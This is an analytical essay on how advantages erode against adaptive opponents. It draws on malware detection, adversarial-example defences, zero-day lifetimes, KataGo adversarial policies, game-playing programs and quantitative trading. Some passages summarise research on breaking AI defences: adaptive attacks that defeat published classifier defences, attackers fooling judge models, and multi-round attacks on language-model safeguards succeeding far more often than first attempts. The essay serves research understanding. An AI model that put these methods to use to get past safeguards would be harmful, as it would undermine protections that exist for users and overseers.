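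Time-ordered tests also don't measure how malware authors would respond to the detector being tested. Nobody wrote the malware of 2019 to get past Trident's rules, so Trident's stable score shows resistance to drift and to evasion aimed at other products. Malware authors who faced the rules could try to evade them directly. Saul and colleagues found that malware that escaped their rules usually had very short behaviour reports, sometimes because the program had crashed. Other malware may have detected the sandbox and hidden its malicious behaviour, a well-known aim of malware authors. They would have a stronger reason to hide it if many customers used such rules.

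### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers have to attack a defence themselves to find out how it fares against people who have studied it, and they have done this repeatedly with image classifiers. An attacker can alter each pixel of a photograph too slightly for people to notice, often by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and make the classifier mistake one object for another. Since about 2014, researchers have proposed many defences and reported that these stop such attacks.

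Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for recognising altered images. They defeated all ten with adaptive attacks, each designed with knowledge of the method it targeted.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why many defences had looked stronger than they were. An attacker normally calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error, then shifts the pixels in the direction that increases it. Seven of the nine defences they studied made this calculation fail or give misleading results, which stopped standard attacks, but images could still be altered to fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues found these alterations in other ways, breaking six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They did not break the other two, which trained the classifier on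 altered images.

By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test a new defence with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the published defences they examined, most of which had already been through some form of adaptive test. They chose the 13 partly for their value as lessons, so the result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. But it shows that inventors tend to attack their own defences less effectively than outsiders who want to break them.

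Unlike the slow ageing of malware detectors, these failures occurred while the classifiers and the photographs stayed the same and only the attacker's knowledge changed. A defence could work against every existing attack when it was published and fail as soon as someone designed an attack for it. Tests with older attacks measured how well the defence dealt with opponents who had never seen it.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. Like an equilibrium strategy, this guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence completely and moves last. However, it covers only the kind of alteration considered in the proof, and attackers outside a laboratory can use other kinds.

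Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made progress even harder to measure. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had helped break the earlier defences. Researchers could agree on which alterations to an image to allow and then count the classifier's mistakes, but there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write to a language model, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers, but it makes mistakes and attackers can fool it too. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers cannot repeat an experiment on the same system.

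Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress, and note that even the simple image problem remains largely unsolved after the last one. They also acknowledge the view that the new problems may be messier because researchers now study real threats instead of simplified ones, and the view that a combination of imperfect safeguards might provide enough security in practice, even if none comes with a guarantee. The last point matters for the argument about erosion because a defence can make an attack impractical without being unbreakable.

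Fixed tests also overstate the robustness of language-model defences. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases when only the attacker's first attempt counted, and in 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker could respond to the defender over 15 rounds.

### Software flaws that stay secret

Attackers also rely on regularities that can erode. A flaw in a widely used program lets an attacker break into many computers in the same way until the developer learns of the flaw and releases a patch. Security specialists call a flaw the developer doesn't know about a zero-day, because the developer has had zero days to fix it.

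The best-known estimate of how long such flaws last comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND. It uses data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws, that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, an exploit and the flaw behind it survived for 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so a few weeks of work could produce an advantage that lasted for years.

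Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws each year. If that rate stayed constant and nothing else destroyed the flaws, the stockpile's value would have a half-life of almost 12 years. Attackers also lose flaws to ordinary drift, which has nothing to do with detection. For example, a developer may rewrite part of a program to make it faster and remove a flaw without noticing it.

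The estimates come from one group's collection. Skilled specialists may look for flaws that others are unlikely to find, which would make their collection last longer than a typical one. The data also end in 2016, before AI systems could do much of the searching.

AI-assisted discovery could shorten these lifetimes considerably. As an illustration, if it raised the yearly chance of disclosure from 5.7% to 30%, the half-life of a stockpile would drop from almost 12 years to just under two. The actual effect depends on who has the better tools and what they do with the flaws they find. A developer who searches a program before releasing it can remove flaws that attackers would otherwise use for years, but attackers with the same tools can replace lost flaws more quickly and may find some that the developer missed.

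After a flaw is disclosed, attackers can still exploit it on any computer whose owner has not installed the patch. For a short time, more people may exploit it than before, because other attackers learn about it from the announcement. Its value then falls as owners update their machines.

### Observation and the last move

Secrecy is much of the reason a software flaw can last seven years while a spam filter learns to recognise a disguise within weeks. Spammers have to send their disguised emails to the people who train the filter, so every campaign provides new training data. The owner of a zero-day reveals nothing by keeping it in reserve and may reveal little by using it rarely. Suppose each use carries a 1% chance of exposing the flaw. An attacker who uses it ten times a year has a 90% chance of still having it at the end of the year. With 200 uses, the chance is 13%. Like a trader with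 a secret signal, the owner has to weigh the gain from each use against the risk of revealing the secret.

Detectors are harder to hide, because an attacker who sees an attempt blocked learns something about the detector and can try a variation. A company can slow this learning by limiting the number of attempts or delaying its response, but it cannot stop it entirely if the attacker can buy the same product and test it in private.

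When both sides can observe each other, much depends on who responds last. In the spam experiment, all 481 emails got through when the spammer responded last, but the filter stopped 388 of them when it was updated after the spammer's change. Attackers can always respond last to a frozen model that defends a system, because its developer makes the final change before release.

If both sides keep adapting, how often an attack works depends on their relative speeds. Suppose attackers need three days to find a disguise that works, and defenders need 27 days to recognise it and update their detector. Over each 30-day cycle, the disguise works for 27 days, or 90% of the time. If defenders cut their response time to three days, it works half the time. But if attackers then use AI to find a new disguise in eight hours, it works 90% of the time again.

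The third premise, about keeping pace with erosion, may therefore hold for a defending system but fail for an equally capable attacking one. A detector has to recognise each new disguise, while an attacker can succeed with a single one that the detector misses. The defender gains the advantage when it can search in private. A developer who uses AI to find and fix a flaw before releasing a program makes the last move on that flaw, and an attacker whose methods depended on it has to look for another.

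## Games and sport: fixed strategies against opponents who study them

Software and share prices change for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of a system's decline its opponents have caused. Games largely avoid this problem because the rules stay the same and a developer can freeze a program so that it keeps playing the same way. If people begin to beat a frozen program that they used to lose to, they have either become better players or found a weakness in it.

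### Three days of public games against OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI built a program, OpenAI Five, that played a restricted version of the game with 17 of its 117 characters. The program learned by playing against itself for ten months, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

OpenAI knew from experience that a program can beat professionals and still have weaknesses. In 2017 its earlier program for one-on-one games defeated several top players. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that visitors to a tournament then played more than 1,000 games against it and found three kinds of trick that worked. In one, a player lured dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase around the map until the program lost its tower.

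OpenAI (2019) opened the new program to the public from 18 to 21 April to learn whether anyone could reliably beat it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that the program won 99.4% of them. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. The program won 99.0% of the other 4,117.

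Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, and one of them won ten games in a row. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once. Luck is unlikely to explain the streak, since even a team with a 50% chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. According to ONE Esports, the team's players avoided fights, spread out across the map and used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so a method that worked once could work again.

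Players also shared ideas about the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, but wins apparently did not become much more common over the three days, which suggests that the ideas did not help most teams. Three teams beat the program in the first 1,000 games, according to WIN.gg, and another 26 got their first win in the remaining 6,257, or about four per 1,000. The winning method may have required too much skill to copy, or the other teams may have had too little time to learn it. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

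The program was still far from unbeatable. After the public games, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch for two months, and it won over 98% of its games against the old one. An equilibrium strategy would have won about half of those games, assuming the rules favour neither side. The public therefore did poorly because the program's weaknesses were hard to find and use in three days.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

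In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, an "adversary", solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could enter any position into KataGo's neural network and see the result, but they did not use its weights.

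Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. After they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

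KataGo chooses its moves by searching possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. More search helped only a little, and KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Although it beats KataGo, the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

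People can exploit the same weakness without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later used the same method to beat several more leading Go programs.

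Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A long record of wins against strong players is therefore weak evidence that a program will beat an opponent who searches for its flaws.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so the second premise, that learned skill consists of regularities from past records, does not explain its weakness. Idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy, but a real program can explore only a tiny part of a game as large as Go. It may rarely meet large rings if neither side has a reason to build them. Opponents can therefore overcome a learned advantage by studying it, even when it does not come from historical data.

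### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that version, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

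Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more ambitious repairs. The first was KataGo's own programme of training on ring positions, which by then had run for more than twice as long. For the second, they alternated nine times between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type was to blame. They attacked each of the repaired programs with newly trained adversaries:

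| Repaired program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
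| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture a stone in return because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. All the other attacks are variations on the ring.

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary had won 82% of 50 games at a million visits, while the best attack on the version of May 2024 won 56% at 65,536 visits. But none of the repairs removed the weakness, and KataGo needed new training for each variation of the attack. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against these attacks, and that the variations make little difference to a human.

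During the nine rounds, the side that had trained last usually won. Each new version of KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and most adversaries could beat the version they had trained against, at least when that version searched little. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

This difference in computing requirements could help a defender who keeps learning. Suppose both sides have equal computing power, so that attackers need 18 days to find a new attack and the developer needs one day to repair it. Attackers then have a working attack on only one day in 19, or about 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the developer notices the attack at once, although an attacker could save it for an important game. Tseng and colleagues believe attackers have the advantage, because each repair leaves room for another attack.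 If the developer stops updating the program, a single successful attack can keep working indefinitely.

### Pluribus and balanced play

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a player's habits can reveal a hand. Someone who bets only with very good cards will soon find that everyone folds. The solution is to bluff at the right rate. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. An opponent whose hand can beat only a bluff gains $200 by calling if the bet is a bluff, and loses $100 otherwise. If one bet in three is a bluff, the average gain from calling is

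(1/3 × $200) − (2/3 × $100) = 0.

The opponent can know this rate exactly and still gain nothing by calling more or less often.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes Pluribus, a program that applies this principle to six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus learned by playing against itself, without any records of human games, and it does not adapt its strategy to its opponents. After the first round of betting, it normally works out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, balances these actions so that they reveal little, and only then chooses the action for its actual cards.

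Thirteen poker professionals took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could track the program's habits. After a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck, Pluribus won an average of $4.80 a hand, or 48 thousandths of the big blind, a compulsory bet of $100. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which beat them by an average of $3.20 a hand.

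Brown and Sandholm infer from the program's fairly steady results over the 12 days that the professionals could not find a weakness to exploit. But the data are too noisy to rule out that the program's advantage shrank. The average of $4.80 a hand has a standard error of $2.50. Even if the advantage had fallen by half, from $6.40 a hand in the first 5,000 hands to $3.20 in the rest, the drop would have been smaller than its standard error of about $5.

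The test was also easier than the one KataGo failed, because nobody trained a program specifically to beat Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm withheld their code because people play poker for money and could have misused it. Opponents therefore could not practise against a private copy.

Pluribus has less theoretical protection than it would in a two-player game. With three or more players, one player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly if the others follow different ones. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the players equally. If each player independently chooses a spot from a different arrangement, two of them may end up side by side.

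Pluribus's training method is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players, so its success is empirical evidence that balanced play can resist study by experts for at least 10,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm contrast two-player equilibrium strategies with the programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, which people learned to beat as they gained experience. They suggest that this may have happened because the programs' training methods do not guarantee an equilibrium.

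### What baseball teams paid for getting on base

A baseball player's on-base percentage measures how often he reaches base, including when he walks there because the pitcher threw too many bad pitches. His slugging percentage counts the bases he gains from hits, so it favours powerful hitters. Michael Lewis's *Moneyball* (2003) describes how the Oakland Athletics won games cheaply by hiring players with high on-base percentages, whom other teams undervalued.

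Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, tested this story with salaries and results from 1999 to 2004. Their estimates for the first four years, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Moneyball Confirmed*, imply that a player whose slugging percentage was 0.010 higher earned about 2% to 3% more. The same difference in on-base percentage changed his salary by between −0.1% and 1.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet according to *Moneyball After 10 Years*, on-base percentage appeared to matter more for winning than the more popular statistics.

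The discount seemed to disappear within a year of the book's publication. Hakes and Sauer found that by then teams no longer got more wins for their money by buying on-base percentage instead of slugging. Their follow-up study, *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency*, describes their earlier evidence as suggesting that the discount shrank as statistical knowledge spread through baseball organisations.

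Later research supports the change but leaves its speed in doubt. Baseball Prospectus summarises year-by-year estimates in which on-base percentage had a significant effect on salaries in only one year between 1996 and 2002. From 2003 to 2011, it had a significant effect on the salaries of free agents, who can sign with any team, in six of the nine years. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* calls the one-year correction surprisingly fast and asks whether the original test measured the right thing. *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer* (Audette, 2020) reproduced the original results but found that newer data raise doubts about how widely the model applies.

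If rivals did remove the discount, they did so by copying Oakland, whereas KataGo's opponents found a way to counter its play. Reaching base still helped teams win, but players who were good at it were no longer cheap. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* argues that managers who still pursue this skill can even put their teams at a disadvantage, while a manager who ignores the statistics may temporarily benefit. This would happen if enough teams bid for the same players and pushed their salaries too high.

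The case also shows that public information can stay profitable for years. Anyone could look up a player's on-base percentage before 2003, so the other teams probably didn't understand its value or weren't confident in it.

### When the rules change too

Dota 2's publisher, Valve, regularly changes the game, and OpenAI had to switch versions eight days before the match against the world champions. OpenAI had developed ways to adapt a trained program to new rules or a redesigned network, and used them more than twenty times. Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after each major change would have taken 40 months instead of 10. But Valve did not make these changes to defeat OpenAI Five, and the rules stayed fixed while the public played against it.

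In markets and computer security, opponents can invent new moves, so a strategy balanced for the old rules may no longer protect the player using it. Similarly, the half-and-half strategy in matching pennies stopped being the best one when the payoff for two heads rose to $3. Experiments with fixed rules cannot measure how often strategies fail in this way or how quickly a system could recover.

An advantage can also erode faster in games than elsewhere. Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they liked against their own copy of KataGo, and their failed attempts used only computing time. A trader looking for a weakness in a rival's system usually has no copy to practise on and has to risk money in each test. The rival may also change the system before the trader learns enough to exploit it.

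## Whether the skill that erodes is the pattern or the ability to find patterns

Programs that learn by self-play are an exception to the second premise, that learned skill consists of regularities from past records. A broader objection is that people can learn a method from records as well as patterns. A researcher who has studied market data for years knows some profitable patterns and how to look for more. Knowing how to look may still be useful after everyone has copied the patterns.

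### Three levels of skill

A goalkeeper preparing for a penalty might know:

- a particular regularity, such as that this striker shoots to the left 70% of the time;
- how opponents tend to respond, such as that strikers usually change sides after a save;
- a method for finding regularities, such as how to study recordings of any striker and check that a habit is real.

The striker can make the 70% figure useless by mixing his shots. Knowing how strikers respond helps for longer, because it lets the goalkeeper predict the change of side. But this pattern will also erode once strikers learn that goalkeepers expect the change. Looking for patterns still works on the next striker who has a habit. It fails only against a striker who uses an equilibrium strategy, picking sides at random in the right proportions, because he has no habit to find.

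A fund can likewise earn a steady income from patterns that all decay. Suppose its researchers find four new trading patterns a year, each of which earns $10 million in its first year and has a half-life of one year. The fund's income, in millions of dollars, is then:

| Year | From the first year's patterns | From all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 5 | 75 |
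| 5 | 2.5 | 77.5 |

Total income approaches 40/(1 − 0.5), or $80 million a year, although the first four patterns are soon almost worthless. If the fund then stopped searching, its income would fall to $40 million the next year and $20 million the year after.

Rivals can reduce the value of the method without learning it. If they copy patterns faster and cut the half-life to six months, each pattern loses three-quarters of its value each year, and the fund's income settles at about $53 million. If they instead search the same data and leave only two patterns a year for the fund to find, it settles at $40 million.

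The second premise is therefore too strong. It fits a system trained only to turn price charts into forecasts. But a system can also learn statistics and programming from its training data, and use them to search new data for patterns that nobody knew about when it was trained. Even a frozen model can do this, since the search doesn't require changing its weights. Whether the search remains profitable depends on the speed of replacement, which the third premise covers.

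### Medallion's record

The strongest evidence that a trading operation can outlast the erosion of the patterns it trades on is the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, the fund's returns averaged 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018.

Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, reproduce the book's figures for the fund's size and trading profit in each year. Averaging the yearly returns over three periods gives:

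| Period | Fund size at the start of each year | Average return before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million to $3.8 billion | 53% |
| 2002–2009 | about $5.2 billion | 81% |
| 2010–2018 | about $10 billion | 72% |

These figures show no decay over three decades, even though the fund became about 500 times larger.

Guo and Liu object to a different use of the figures. Many accounts compound the yearly returns as if the fund had reinvested all its profits. At that rate, the original $20 million would have grown to $78 trillion by the end of 2018, but the fund's actual trading profits were a little over $100 billion. Renaissance paid out most of the profits, so they did not compound. Guo and Liu estimate that the true compound return before fees was 31.8% a year, with 51.8% for the first 14 years and 19.1% for the last 17.

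That drop is not evidence that the fund's skill eroded. Guo and Liu's measure treats profits as earning nothing once the fund pays them out, so it falls even if the fund trades equally well every year. In their own example, a fund that earns 50% a year on the same capital for ten years and pays out the profits has a compound return of only 19.6%. The yearly returns are a better guide to whether the fund's trading skill lasted.

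### How the fund made money

Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, cites the book's account that Medallion holds thousands of short-term positions at once, some for a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades.

Such a small advantage can produce steady profits if the fund makes enough trades. Suppose each trade independently wins or loses $1, with an average gain of 1.5 cents. After 10,000 trades, the expected profit is $150, but the standard deviation is about $100, so there is a 7% chance of a loss. After a million trades, the expected profit is $15,000 and the standard deviation is $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible. Real trades are not fully independent, which makes the results less certain. Zuckerman also told Whyte that people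 overlook how much Medallion gains from cheap borrowed money, which multiplies the return on its own capital.

A small advantage is also hard for rivals to detect. Even a rival who saw every trade made by a rule that is right 50.75% of the time would need about 18,000 trades before the expected profit was two standard errors above zero. Such a rule therefore only weakly meets the first condition for erosion, that other agents can observe the regularity.

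Medallion's long success could mean that Renaissance kept finding new patterns or that its old ones kept working. Duprey writes in *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) that Renaissance designed its strategy to evolve and that returns stayed high after Simons stepped back from daily management in 2010. If the firm kept replacing worn-out signals, the third premise failed in its case. But Campbell Harvey, a finance professor whom Whyte interviewed, thinks that good ideas from years ago "have had very long legs" because employees rarely leave and take them to competitors. If so, many of the original patterns may never have eroded much. Both explanations could be partly right, but Renaissance keeps its signals secret, so outsiders can't tell how many it has had to replace.

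Renaissance also limits how heavily it uses its signals. According to Fortune (2024), Simons believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund became too large. He closed the fund to new money in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and paid out profits every year to keep it at around $10 billion. The trader with a secret signal faced the same choice between using it heavily and making it last.

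The finance professor Bradford Cornell told Whyte he was "dumbfounded" when he saw Medallion's returns. In his paper *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* he calculated that $100 invested in US shares at the start of 1988 would have grown to $1,910 by the end of 2018. An investor who perfectly predicted which months to hold shares and which to hold Treasury bills would have ended with $331,288. For Medallion, he compounded the yearly returns, a method Guo and Liu reject, and got almost $400 million from the same $100. He also tested whether known risk factors could account for the returns and concluded that no adequate explanation was consistent with an efficient market.

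In *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend*, Calvello (2020) replied that Cornell's conclusion assumes investing is essentially a human activity. A machine might profit from patterns that people cannot put into words. That could explain why the strategy is hard to understand, but not why rivals, who also have machines, failed to find the same patterns.

The scale of the profits matters as much to the argument about erosion as the rate of return. Medallion's total profits over 31 years equal about 0.2% of the value of the US stock market at the end of 2020, which Guo and Liu give as $51 trillion. A market can therefore be close to efficient as a whole and still support one extraordinarily profitable fund.

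### Luck, secrecy and other funds

Luck cannot plausibly explain Medallion's returns, even though the best record among thousands of funds would look impressive if none had any skill. Medallion earned more than 30% before fees in each of the 29 years from 1990 to 2018. If 10,000 funds each had a 50% chance of earning that much in any year, which is far too generous, the chance that even one would do it 29 times in a row is about 1 in 54,000.

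Medallion shows that a fund's advantage can last for decades, but we can't infer from it how often other funds achieve this, since people discuss Medallion because it succeeded. Whyte notes that others have tried and failed to reproduce its returns.

Secrecy makes the details uncertain. Duprey writes that the fund has never had a losing year, but the book's figures show zero trading profit in 1989, so investors must have lost money after fees. For 2016, the book gives a return of 68.6% before fees. Fees of 5% of assets and 44% of profits would reduce that to about 36%, but Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 25% after fees.

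Recent figures are even scarcer. Hedgeweek, citing Zuckerman, reports a 30% return in 2024. That is below the long-run average of 39% if it is after fees, and less than half the usual return if it is before fees. One year is too little data to show that the advantage is shrinking.

Renaissance's funds for outside investors are a useful comparison because the same firm runs them. In 2020, when Medallion reportedly gained 76%, the Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha fund lost 31.6%, according to Institutional Investor. That fund and a sister fund together managed $29.3 billion before 2020. By late 2024 they had merged and managed $3.6 billion. The Diversified Alpha fund was up 14% for 2026 by the end of July, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026), which is still an ordinary return by Medallion's standards.

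The outside funds follow different strategies, probably because Medallion's cannot absorb more money. To produce returns like Medallion's, the firm therefore needed patterns that larger funds could not exploit profitably, as well as skilled researchers and a good method.

Research on mutual funds gives little reason to expect winners to keep winning. Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), the standard study of US funds, found that differences in costs and exposure to common patterns such as momentum explained almost all of the persistence in returns. The main exception was the worst funds, which tended to keep doing badly. These results may not fully apply to hedge funds, which trade and borrow more.

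A fund's returns can also fall while its managers stay just as skilled. Harvey points out that successful funds often accept more money and then earn a lower return on it. For example, a team that can extract $20 million a year from the market earns 20% on $100 million but only 2% on $1 billion. So managers may have lasting skill even if their returns persist only weakly. Medallion may have stayed on top partly because it refused the money that would have lowered its returns.

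A fund's long run of weak returns can end. NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* reports that Bridgewater's Pure Alpha II fund earned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024 and then 34% in 2025. The firm had replaced many staff and reduced the money it managed, but markets were also unusually volatile that year, so the improvement could reflect skill, luck or both.

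### A race in which only relative speed pays

Sometimes everyone knows the pattern, and traders compete only to act on it first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) studies two products that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies: ES, a futures contract, and SPY, a fund whose shares trade like those of a company. Their prices move together almost perfectly over longer periods but not from one millisecond to the next. If ES rises first, a fast trader can sell ES and buy SPY before SPY's price catches up.

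According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median duration of such opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit per opportunity stayed about the same. A trader who needed 50 milliseconds to react could have reached more than half of the opportunities in 2005, but fewer than half in 2011.

The profit did not shrink, because it depends on how far one price moves before the other responds. If a sudden rise in ES leaves SPY 10 cents too cheap, the first trader to arrive earns the 10 cents, whether that takes 97 milliseconds or 7 milliseconds. Faster trading changes who earns the money and how long the gap stays open, but new gaps of the same size appear whenever one price jumps.

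The pattern did not erode when measured by profit per opportunity, but each firm's speed advantage did, because its value depended entirely on how fast rivals were. If two firms each spend $20 million to become one millisecond faster, neither gains on the other. A firm that stops investing soon earns nothing from the pattern, even though it knows the pattern as well as before. A better method for finding patterns would not help it compete on speed either.

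Cramton and colleagues blame the rules of the exchange. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so the smallest lead can decide who gets the whole profit. They propose that exchanges collect orders and execute them together at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. A one-millisecond lead would then matter only if news arrived in roughly the last millisecond before the orders were executed, or about 1% of the time. Traders who learned the news in time would compete on price instead. How long this kind of advantage lasts therefore depends partly on the exchange's rules, which neither side chooses.

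### Markets that look random to some traders

Speed can determine who profits from a known pattern, and other resources can determine who is able to see one. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) proposes calling a market efficient only relative to given resources, such as time or memory. The market is efficient for traders with those resources if no strategy they can carry out makes a profit.

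In their model, a trader's memory is the number of past returns the trader can use. Suppose returns come in groups of three. The first two are each +1 or −1 at random, and the third is +1 if they were equal and −1 if they differed. A trader who remembers only the last return can't predict the next one, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the last one was. A trader who remembers two can always bet that the next return will be +1 if the last two were equal and −1 otherwise. This bet is always right on the third return in each group and right half the time on the other two, so it is right two times out of three overall.

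Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that, however many past returns a trader can remember, there is a similar market that looks random to that trader but not to a trader who remembers one more.

Traders in the model also change the market. A correct forecast moves the return one unit towards zero, and a wrong one moves it one unit further away. In one example, the returns −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 repeat indefinitely. After seeing −1 and then 1, a trader who remembers two returns does best to predict a fall, which is right two times out of three. Once this trader has acted on the best forecasts, the returns become 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, because the first six forecasts were right and the seventh was wrong. A trader who remembered five returns would have forecast the seventh correctly too, reducing it from 2 to 1.

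The paper also constructs a market in which a trader with less memory creates new opportunities for one with more. After the weaker trader has acted, the stronger one earns more than was possible before, and more than if a trader with as much memory as its own had gone first. A frozen model could play the weaker part, since its forecasts would keep distorting prices in the same way until someone replaced it.

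The model has no trading costs, and traders act one after another. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend the second assumption by noting that some popular strategies update only once a month, which gives faster traders time to exploit them. But the model proves only that such markets are possible and does not estimate how common they are.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit

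*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar idea to define good reasoning about mathematics. Its reasoner assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities each day as a separate process proves more theorems. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 75% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 75 cents.

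A trader in this market is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, that specify what to buy and sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them, which roughly means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this criterion.

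Suppose very late digits of π are too hard to predict efficiently, and about one in ten is a 7. If the reasoner permanently priced "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share for each digit and gain an average of 5 cents a share forever. The criterion rules this out, so the price has to approach 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument that the reasoner must eventually learn any pattern an efficient method could identify, because otherwise a trader could exploit the mispricing.

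As with the coin, betting changes only the prices. A trader with much more computing power might be able to calculate the digits in time and buy only the sevens, gaining 90 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework could use a stricter limit on traders' computing time, which would produce "dumber" reasoners that run faster. Prices are therefore unexploitable only by a particular class of trader.

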